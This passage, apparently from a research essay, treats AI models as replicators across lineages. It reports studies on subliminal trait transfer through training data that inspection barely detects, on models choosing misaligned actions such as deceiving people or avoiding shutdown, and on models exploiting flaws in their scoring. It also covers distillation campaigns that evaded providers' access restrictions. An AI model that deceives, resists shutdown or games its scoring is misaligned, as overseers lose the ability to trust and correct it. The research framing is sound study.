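Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ can solve. Since nobody can observe this value in advance, the system estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far. In an invented example, the two measures disagree:

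| Tests passed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| First child | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second child | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Whole clade | 12 of 30 (40%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as a parent again, because A has the higher score and both have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B.

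Wang and colleagues then measured how well each kind of score correlated with the long-term success of an agent's descendants. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, rely on agents' own performance. Across two benchmarks, the correlations for these systems ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and 0.63 on Polyglot.

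This is good evidence that the two measures can rank agents differently, but it probably overstates how different they are. The clade estimate uses results from some of the descendants whose success it is meant to indicate. It also pools more tests, so it is less noisy. An agent's own score from a few tests could correlate poorly with its descendants' success even if its true ability predicted that success fairly well.

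The Huxley-Gödel Machine also found a better agent, which scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the best agents from the two earlier systems. The machine used 2.38 times less processor time. But the systems differed in more than their measure of fitness. The earlier ones tested each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine could stop testing a weak agent and return to an older, more promising one. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The correlations are therefore a cleaner comparison of the two measures than the final scores.

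The clade measure also has theoretical support. Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm given its exact values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of the budget, and that finding proofs uses none.

Like Harris's lineage exponent, clade metaproductivity measures an agent by its descendants, but only up to a fixed end point, and it counts only the best one. A clade with one excellent agent and 99 useless ones would score very well under this definition. The estimate would be lower for such a clade because it averages over tests, although the system gives stronger agents more tests, which moves the average towards the best agent's score. An agent's own score, the pooled score of its clade and the score of its best descendant are therefore three different measures,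 and any two of them can rank agents differently.

A later paper from the University of Cambridge, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), describes a system that also scores agents by their descendants, so that it can detect changes whose benefits appear only later. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the same weakness by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. Their children can then inherit better ways of producing variation.

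In that system, the part of an agent that proposes changes can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results, so a useful idea can move into a lineage that does not descend from its inventor. Neither an agent's own score nor its clade's would show this influence. Wang and colleagues recognise that an agent can affect others outside its clade by supplying new information, and define a broader measure that would include this, but they consider it too hard to estimate.

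## Experiments on traits passed to later models through training data

Developers train new language models on text that older models produced, so language models can influence models outside their own line of descent on a far larger scale than self-improving coding agents can. An idea or disposition could therefore outlast the model that first had it. To count as a replicator, it would have to pass from a model into text, from that text into a later model, and from the later model into more text. Most experiments cover only part of this cycle.

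### Distillation as inheritance

Distillation passes traits from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) through the teacher's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from large models to smaller ones with little loss of performance. No weights pass between the two, so they can differ in size and design. Developers can also target specific skills through their choice of prompts, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out, whereas animals have no comparable way to choose what they inherit.

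A student model can learn its teacher's way of working as well as its answers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student had acquired Claude's full range of actions. But its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. With so small a difference, it is doubtful that the resemblance had much to do with success, which is required for it to count as heredity.

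The teacher's owner can make copying less accurate by hiding some of the output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes tests on coding and defensive security in which OpenAI trained some student models on a teacher's exact step-by-step reasoning and others on summaries of it. The students trained on the exact reasoning did better.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

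Students can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

1. They made a teacher by instructing a model to love a certain animal and think about it all the time.
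2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, producing 30,000 completions.
3. A filter rejected everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining completions.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these numbers, starting from a fresh copy of the model that they had used for the teacher. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction.
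5. Both students answered questions about their preferences that didn't mention the animal.

The students often came to prefer the teacher's animal. The effect was larger for politicians. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50, so someone inspecting the training data would be unlikely to spot the trait.

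However, the effect varied with the animal, the model and the type of data. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name that animal. Ministral 8B, one of the three models, showed almost no effect. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student's in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the preference almost stopped passing to students. Students also learned shifts the researchers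 had picked at random, although these produced no recognisable trait. Distillation can therefore copy features of a teacher whether or not we can recognise them as traits.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments train only an adapter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions used in testing. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with its training instructions, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%.

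### How far the effect depends on a shared starting model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same model or from two that behaved alike. They also proved that if the two start from identical weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from what the teacher learned. Blank and colleagues suggest that transfer fails between different models because they represent the same concept by different directions in their activations.

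Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and varied the initial random weights, the order of the training data, and the models' size and design. They also got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so Nief and colleagues' negative result does not hold in every case. The table shows how often students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much those students exceeded their matched controls.

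| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

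Traits also transfer between different models, but usually much more weakly. Among OLMo models, the median increase was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model, and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when they were different models, whether or not they had started from the same weights.

Tang and colleagues found that when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a preference passed even between different models, in 26 of 30 pairings. In a comparison of small Pythia models, sharing the teacher's starting model gave students no consistent advantage. But ordinary text doesn't contain these probabilities, so mainly developers who can run the teacher themselves can train students this way.

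These results count against treating the trait alone as the unit of selection. The same numbers can give one model a strong preference and leave another almost unchanged, so a hidden trait has no single fitness across all models. The trait could still be a replicator, since a gene also does nothing without a cell that can express it. But the trait's fitness has to be defined for a particular population of models that can acquire it. For traits hidden in numbers, that population is mostly one model and its close relatives. Such traits would spread best where developers distil one model into another from the same family, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

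Even within a family, models differ in how well they pass on and acquire traits. In one set of tests, the smallest Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 17 times its size, but acquired little from any of them. A single trait may also be too small to treat as the unit of selection. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on each of 30 traits affected the other 29, and found clusters of related traits that tended to pass together, so selection for one trait could make the others in its cluster common too. The experiments only used teachers and students that started from the same model, so traits may cluster differently in different models.

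### One preference over ten generations

A replicator has to survive repeated copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those numbers. Each new model then wrote numbers to train the next fresh copy, for ten generations. Only the first model was trained on text about owls.

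When the researchers asked the models to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. Across three such lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The unmodified Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. So a preference can persist in later models even if only numbers pass from one generation to the next.

After the first generation, the rate of mentioning owls fell by an average of about 10% per generation. Under the Price equation, if the rest of the population never mentions owls, the owl-loving models would need about 11% more successors than the average model (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11) to keep the population's average rate steady.

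Counting mentions can miss a trait that is still there. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding the tenth-generation shift to an untouched Qwen model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the standard instructions. Nobody has tested whether a model that never shows the preference can still pass it on.

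Teachers with the same trait also differed in how much usable data they produced. Eight teachers, whose training differed only in its random seed, all mentioned owls every time, but the filter kept from 1.5% to 96.5% of their number sequences. In a separate lineage, the trait died out because the teacher mostly answered in words, which left its student little to train on. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three successful lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates of decay may not be typical.

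### Documents about how AI behaves

Ideas in plain language might spread more easily between models, since many models can read the same sentence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in training data influence how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

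The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written artificial documents about some of the scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Material about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios held back |
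|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back scenarios are the better test, because the training data included thousands of documents on situations similar to each of the others. In the held-back scenarios, the documents about good behaviour had a large effect and those about bad behaviour had none.

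All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

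The models were small and chose between two written options, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites similar evidence from other researchers. Training on documents that said language models often exploit flaws in their scoring made models do so more, and training on documents that said the opposite made them do so less.

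Dispositions conveyed in plain text also seem less tied to one model family. Tice and colleagues' documents came from six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but influenced new models that inherited no weights from any of the six. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) likewise reports that a single body of text changed dispositions in several model families. The idea that AIs behave well is thus a better candidate for a free-standing replicator than a preference hidden in numbers.

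Half of the cycle, however, has not been shown. The six models wrote about good and bad behaviour because the researchers asked them to, so the documents may not reflect the writers' own dispositions. No one tested whether a model that had read about well-behaved AIs would write more such stories, or whether later developers would choose to train on them. An idea reproduces only if its readers also help to spread it. People may supply that step, for example by reposting what a persona has written.

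### What repeated copying loses

Earlier studies of models trained on each other's output tracked the full range of what a model can write, rather than one preference. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models can collapse when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes model collapse as a gradual loss of information about the original data.

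Model collapse can occur even when the model is just a bell curve. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 more from the new curve and repeats. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance, which measures how spread out the numbers are, falls by 1% each round and reaches about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that the variance converges to zero. Rare values disappear first, because when a sample misses them, there is nothing to copy. The process resembles genetic drift, the random loss of variants in small populations. It needs no selection, and when models are the units, it belongs in the copying term of the Price equation.

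Later researchers kept human data in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when artificial data accumulated alongside the original human data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes an unresolved dispute over this remedy, with some researchers finding that collapse persists in mixed data and others finding that accumulation only delays it. Adding new human data in every round looks more reliable, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which this prevented collapse.

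Long chains of models may therefore need people as a source of variety, even if models write most of the text. Vo and colleagues' chains avoided part of the problem because each student started from an intact copy of Qwen, so any damage could reach the next generation only through the numbers.

### How much text from models reaches their successors

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend on which pages are counted. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of web pages in a July 2026 sample, which included many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, Pew's figure was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew warns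 that these are not a random subset of the web.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, according to the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite looked only at English-language articles and lists, using a large public archive that AI developers often use for training.

Neither estimate gives the share of AI text in training data, because developers discard some pages and use others several times. Both estimates also combine the output of every model. To measure a particular model's influence on its successors, we would need to know which model wrote which text and what later developers did with it.

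Deliberate distillation is easier to trace. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

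In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter because it uses its accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

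Even if these figures are right, they measure how much training data the companies gathered, not what their models learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered more than MiniMax's 13 million if they covered harder problems or filled larger gaps in the model's abilities.

The reports show how quickly one source can replace another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. After OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A model's influence on its successors therefore depends on how easy its outputs are to obtain as well as on how good they are. This influence is an odd measure of success for a company, because a model can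 score highly against its owner's wishes. O’Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. This deliberate improvement may make the newer model less fit by this measure.

### Measuring a model's influence on its successors

One way to define a model's influence is to compare a later model with the one its developer would have produced without the earlier model's outputs. If $z$ is the later model's score on some trait, and $z_{-A}$ is the score it would have had without model A's outputs, A's influence on that trait is

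$$I_A=z-z_{-A}$$

To measure this, researchers first need to trace a route from A to the later model. A resemblance is not enough, since two models can write alike because both trained on the same websites. Account records can establish a route, as in Anthropic's case, but tracing it becomes harder if developers buy other people's conversations with a model, a practice that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls an elusive route. A company can also watermark its model's output by slightly favouring certain words. Vo and colleagues describe earlier research in which a purpose-built test could detect such a watermark in a student model trained on the text. Detecting the watermark would show that the student had used the text, but not how much it had learned from it.

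The second term, $z_{-A}$, requires a comparison model trained without A's outputs. In the number experiments this is the control student, which takes little compute because it only needs some fine-tuning. Training from scratch takes far more. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and one run per condition isn't enough to measure how much the results vary by chance. The comparison model also needs suitable data to replace A's outputs, or the difference may come from training on less text.

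Most models learn from many sources, so the measure needs a rule for dividing credit among them. A simple one is to count training samples. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) writes $n_t^{(m)}$ for the number of samples that model $m$ takes from an earlier model $t$, and $n^{(m)}$ for its total, so model $t$'s direct share is $n_t^{(m)}/n^{(m)}$. Shares can also be traced back through several generations. Suppose model 3 takes 20% of its data from model 1, 50% from model 2 and the rest from people, and model 2 took 60% of its own data from model 1. Model 1's total share in model 3 is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 50%.

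But samples differ in their effects, and counting them doesn't measure this. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 1% of a model's initial training, using less than a tenth as many tokens. After safety training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given such documents throughout initial training.

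Training comparison models without a given source measures that source's effect directly, but can understate it when sources overlap. In an invented example, a model chooses misaligned actions 45% of the time without sources A and B, 10% with A alone, 12% with B alone and 9% with both. Removing A from the full mixture raises the rate by 3 percentage points, and removing B raises it by 1. These effects add up to 4 points, but the two sources together lowered the rate by 36.

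The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. A lowers the rate by 35 points if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 19. B gets 17, the average of 33 and 1, and the two add up to 36. The drawback is that the rule needs a model for every combination of sources. Ten sources would require 1,024 models, or about 20 million H100 hours at the scale of Tice and colleagues' experiment.

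The answer also depends on whether the trait is measured before or after safety training. In the scenarios that the documents covered, text about badly behaved AIs made Tice and colleagues' model behave worse at first, but better than the ordinary model after that training.

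## What public model repositories show about copying and descent

Developers can also pass on a model's traits by copying its weights, which leaves much better records than training on its outputs. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, lets anyone download a model, change it and upload the result. Uploaders can declare which model they started from, so researchers can treat weights and model families as units of selection and count their copies and descendants.

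### Family trees of published models

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. Every model has metadata, a short structured text that can list its licence, task, languages, downloads and declared parents. The researchers linked models to their parents to form family trees. The trees include fine-tunes, adapters and merges, as well as quantizations, which are copies with the weights rounded to save memory.

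Families vary widely in size. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members across five generations. IBM's original model has 18 children, 13 of them quantizations, and all 128 later descendants come from two fine-tunes among the other five. Some families are far larger, and a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but long lines are unusual. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and the parent was itself a recorded fine-tune of another model in only 40,922 of them (21%). Most published fine-tunes are therefore a single step from the start of their recorded line, which gives selection little chance to build up complex traits over many generations.

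To measure family resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata, gave rarer terms more weight, and scored how similar two models' counts were. They repeated the analysis with two other ways of comparing text, and applied all three methods to model cards, the pages where developers describe their models. All six analyses gave broadly the same results. This part of the study covered only fine-tunes, because quantizations and adapters seldom have offspring. The researchers estimated the averages from samples because a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings to compare.

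Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs of models did. Resemblance also fell with distance in the family tree, as expected. But siblings usually resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, which simple descent can't explain.

### Why siblings can be more alike than parent and child

In simple asexual descent, each child copies one parent and changes a few traits at random. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10, a child shares 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling, because siblings usually change different traits. If every child instead makes the same eight changes and only the other two are random, each child still shares 90 traits with its parent but about 96 with a sibling.

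The Hugging Face records fit the second case, because mutations are frequent and mostly go in one direction. For a trait that can have several values, such as the languages a model supports, Laufer and colleagues define the mutation rate between a parent's set of values $t_p$ and a child's set $t_c$ as

$$m=1-\frac{|t_p\cap t_c|}{|t_p\cup t_c|}$$

If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, they share one language out of three, so the rate is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. For a trait with a single value, the rate is the percentage of children that differ from their parent. This rate was 15% for licences and 23% for tasks.

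Licences tended to change from restrictive ones, such as Google's Gemma licence and Meta's Llama licence, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that matched the direction of 84% of the changes, whereas random changes would match any order about half the time. Fine-tunes also listed fewer languages than their parents, and more often listed only English. On average, a parent's documentation, called a model card, was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase indicating that software had written them.

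Some of the new licences may break the terms of the old ones. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, but uploaders often relabel such models as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some uploaders may also fill in a familiar licence without checking the parent's.

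The records still pass Godfrey-Smith's test for heredity, since parents and children are more alike than models drawn at random. But resemblance between siblings doesn't reliably show what they inherited, because fine-tunes of the same model can get the same features from popular software or their uploaders' habits rather than from their parent.

Fast, directed mutation can also outweigh selection. In a hypothetical example, half of all parent models have a restrictive licence, and they leave an average of 1.2 children each, compared with 1.0 for the rest. If every child kept its parent's licence, the share of restrictive licences would rise from 50% to about 55%. But if 15% of the restrictive parents' children switch to a permissive licence and none switch the other way, the share falls to about 46%, even though models with restrictive licences left more children.

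Laufer and colleagues compare parents with the children those parents actually had, so the trends they attribute to environmental pressures belong in the copying term of the Price equation rather than the selection term. To detect selection, they would have to check whether models with a permissive licence leave more offspring than others. The one association they report between a trait and success is that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those academic papers have, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. The DOI may not cause this difference, because people also tend to choose models that are already popular and well documented.

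Metadata describes a model but does not determine how it behaves. Someone can completely rewrite a model's description while leaving nearly all of its weights unchanged, or retrain the model heavily and keep the description. The mutation rates therefore measure changes in metadata, and the weights may have changed much more or much less.

### Inferring ancestry that nobody declared

Uploaders don't have to name a parent model, and nobody checks whether they name the right one. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), an early attempt to infer ancestry from behaviour, borrows a method that geneticists use to compare populations. It treats a short piece of text as a gene and the different ways a model might continue it as alleles, the variants of that gene. A model that continues a text in one way 80% of the time is then like a population in which 80% of the gene copies are one variant.

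If $P_1(a|g)$ is the probability that the first model continues text $g$ with $a$, and $P_2(a|g)$ is the same for the second, their similarity is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a|g)^2\;\sum_{g,a}P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

For example, suppose one text has two possible continuations. The first model produces them 80% and 20% of the time, and the second model produces them 60% and 40% of the time. The numerator is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, the denominator is about 0.59, and the similarity is about 0.94. Two models that never produced the same continuation would score zero.

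Yax and colleagues found that sampling 32 continuations for each of 128 texts gave a good balance between precision and the number of queries. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models split words into tokens differently. A standard algorithm then turned the similarities among 111 open and 45 closed models into trees, which mostly grouped known families together. The branches were correctly arranged for five models from the company Mistral whose history was known.

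The method can't distinguish a parent from its child, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. It also places every model at the tip of a branch, as biologists do with living species whose ancestors are extinct, although an AI model's parent is often still available. And two models can produce similar text because they trained on the same data or because one was distilled from the other. This is a problem when trying to establish whether someone copied the weights, but not if a lineage is defined to include traits inherited by any route.

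*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for copied weights. The test subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent had before its training. The result is a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child came from the parent, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's responses. A small neural network, trained on model pairs with known relationships, turns the comparison into a score.

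In families of image classifiers, scores clustered at 0.83–0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39–0.45 for models one generation further apart. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. These gaps are wide enough to distinguish related models from unrelated ones over four generations, but the longest lines of descent on Hugging Face are about ten times as long. The test also requires both models' weights, the parent's initial weights and suitable test inputs. Shang and colleagues imagine a trusted authority obtaining these in a legal dispute. The authority would still need a suspected parent, because the test examines one candidate at a time.

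### Rebuilding a whole tree

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, reconstruct entire trees, including who came first, without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to that task's training examples, and its descendants inherit much of the increase. For every pair of models $f$ and $m$, Ogawa and colleagues measure how much the average log-probability of the right answers changes from $f$ to $m$ on each task. If $f$ is the parent, only the task that $m$ trained on should show a large increase. They score the pair as

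$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max\left(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest changes and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the resulting maths model on translation. The translation model has gained 0.4 on maths and 0.3 on translation over the base model, so the base model scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 as its parent. It has gained only 0.3 on translation over the maths model, so the maths model scores 0.3 and is the better candidate. The translation model scores −0.3 as the parent of the maths model, so the score also shows which model descends from which. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

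Ogawa and colleagues tested this method, TRACE-Edge, on 25 trees they had built, each containing seven or nine models. They also tested a variant, TRACE-Set, which estimates all the tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer. The table shows how often each method identified the right parent, first using the models' training examples and then new examples of the same tasks.

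| Method | With the training examples | With new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Linking models with similar outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Assuming that every model came straight from the base | 32% | 32% |

The methods work fairly well for someone who has the training data, such as a company checking work it paid for. An outsider with only new examples would get nearly half the parents wrong. The problem is much easier with access to the weights, because linking models with similar weights recovered every connection in every tree, though not which model in each pair was the parent.

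Even these results depend on the favourable assumptions that the investigator knows the base model and every task used for fine-tuning, that each model has one parent and one new task, and that no intermediate model is missing. Ogawa and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the base model if it is unknown. If the maths model in the example had never been published, the base model would be the best remaining candidate for parent, and the algorithm would record its grandchild as its child. Such gaps are probably common outside the laboratory, because developers have little reason to publish every version they make.

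How serious these errors are depends on the unit of selection. If the unit is an individual set of weights, they are a serious problem, because they can lead an investigator to credit one fine-tune with another's offspring. If the unit is the family, mistakes about how its members are connected don't change its size, as long as the investigator knows which models belong to it.

### Models with more than one parent

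Merged models are harder to fit into a family tree because they have several parents. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and leave merges out of their analysis of resemblance. Ogawa and colleagues also exclude them. Including merges turns the tree into a network in which branches can rejoin, though no model can be its own ancestor.

Merging makes it unclear how to count descendants. Suppose someone merges models A and B, taking 70% of each weight from A and 30% from B, and people derive 100 more models from the result. If A and B each get full credit, the merge and its 100 derivatives count as 202 descendants. Dividing the credit 70 to 30 keeps the total at 101, but the trait that made the merge popular may have come entirely from B. Counting only the first parent listed, as Laufer and colleagues did when measuring the shape of the trees, makes the result depend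 on the order in which the uploader listed the parents.

Merges are still rare compared with other kinds of derived model. Laufer and colleagues think that if merges became common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up connected in one network, and families would no longer be separate competitors. However, two models can be averaged number by number only if their weights have the same layout, so many merges probably combine models derived from the same base model. In that case, the base model gets full credit for the merge no matter how the credit is split between the parents, and separate families remain separate.

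### Downloads, derivatives and copies in use

If weights are the replicators, the number of copies seems the obvious measure of their fitness, and the closest public figure is the number of downloads. A download count shows how often people or programs fetched a model's files from one site over some period, and it can include repeated downloads by the same user. Hugging Face (2026) says that automated systems, such as those that test software after every change, inflate the counts for small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instead uses Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicates, and describes the public figures as less precise.

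The count also misses most of what happens after a download. A company can download a model once and run it on thousands of servers, while someone else downloads it and never opens the file. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* notes that download counts leave out private deployments and use through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

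Counting the models derived from a model is a different measure of success from counting downloads, and is closer to counting offspring. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models derived directly from it. A likely reason is that many programs can use a filter unchanged, while people often want an image generator to work in a particular style.

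Which models appear most successful also depends on how long downloads are counted. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But some old models are still downloaded years later. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report Hugging Face published in August, none of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2026 and 13 dated from 2022. One small model that helps software search text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Counting only the month after release would favour new models that attract attention, while counting over a longer period would favour small models that other software depends on.

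### Which families and countries are ahead

Qwen, a group of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads in both downloads and derivatives. The table's figures come from Hugging Face's August report, as given in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. The number of Meta derivatives is calculated from the statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many.

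| Models from | Downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 | Derived models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

The three rank in the same order on both measures, but Qwen has nearly five times as many downloads as Google and less than twice as many derivatives. This is partly because the downloads cover only 2026, while the derivatives have built up over several years. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

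Other sources give very different totals. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes this as the total for six months, while CCPIT describes it as the total to date. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026 for all the open language models it tracked, about as many as the August report gives for Qwen in 2026 alone. These sources cover different models, sites and periods, so it is safest to compare model families within a single source.

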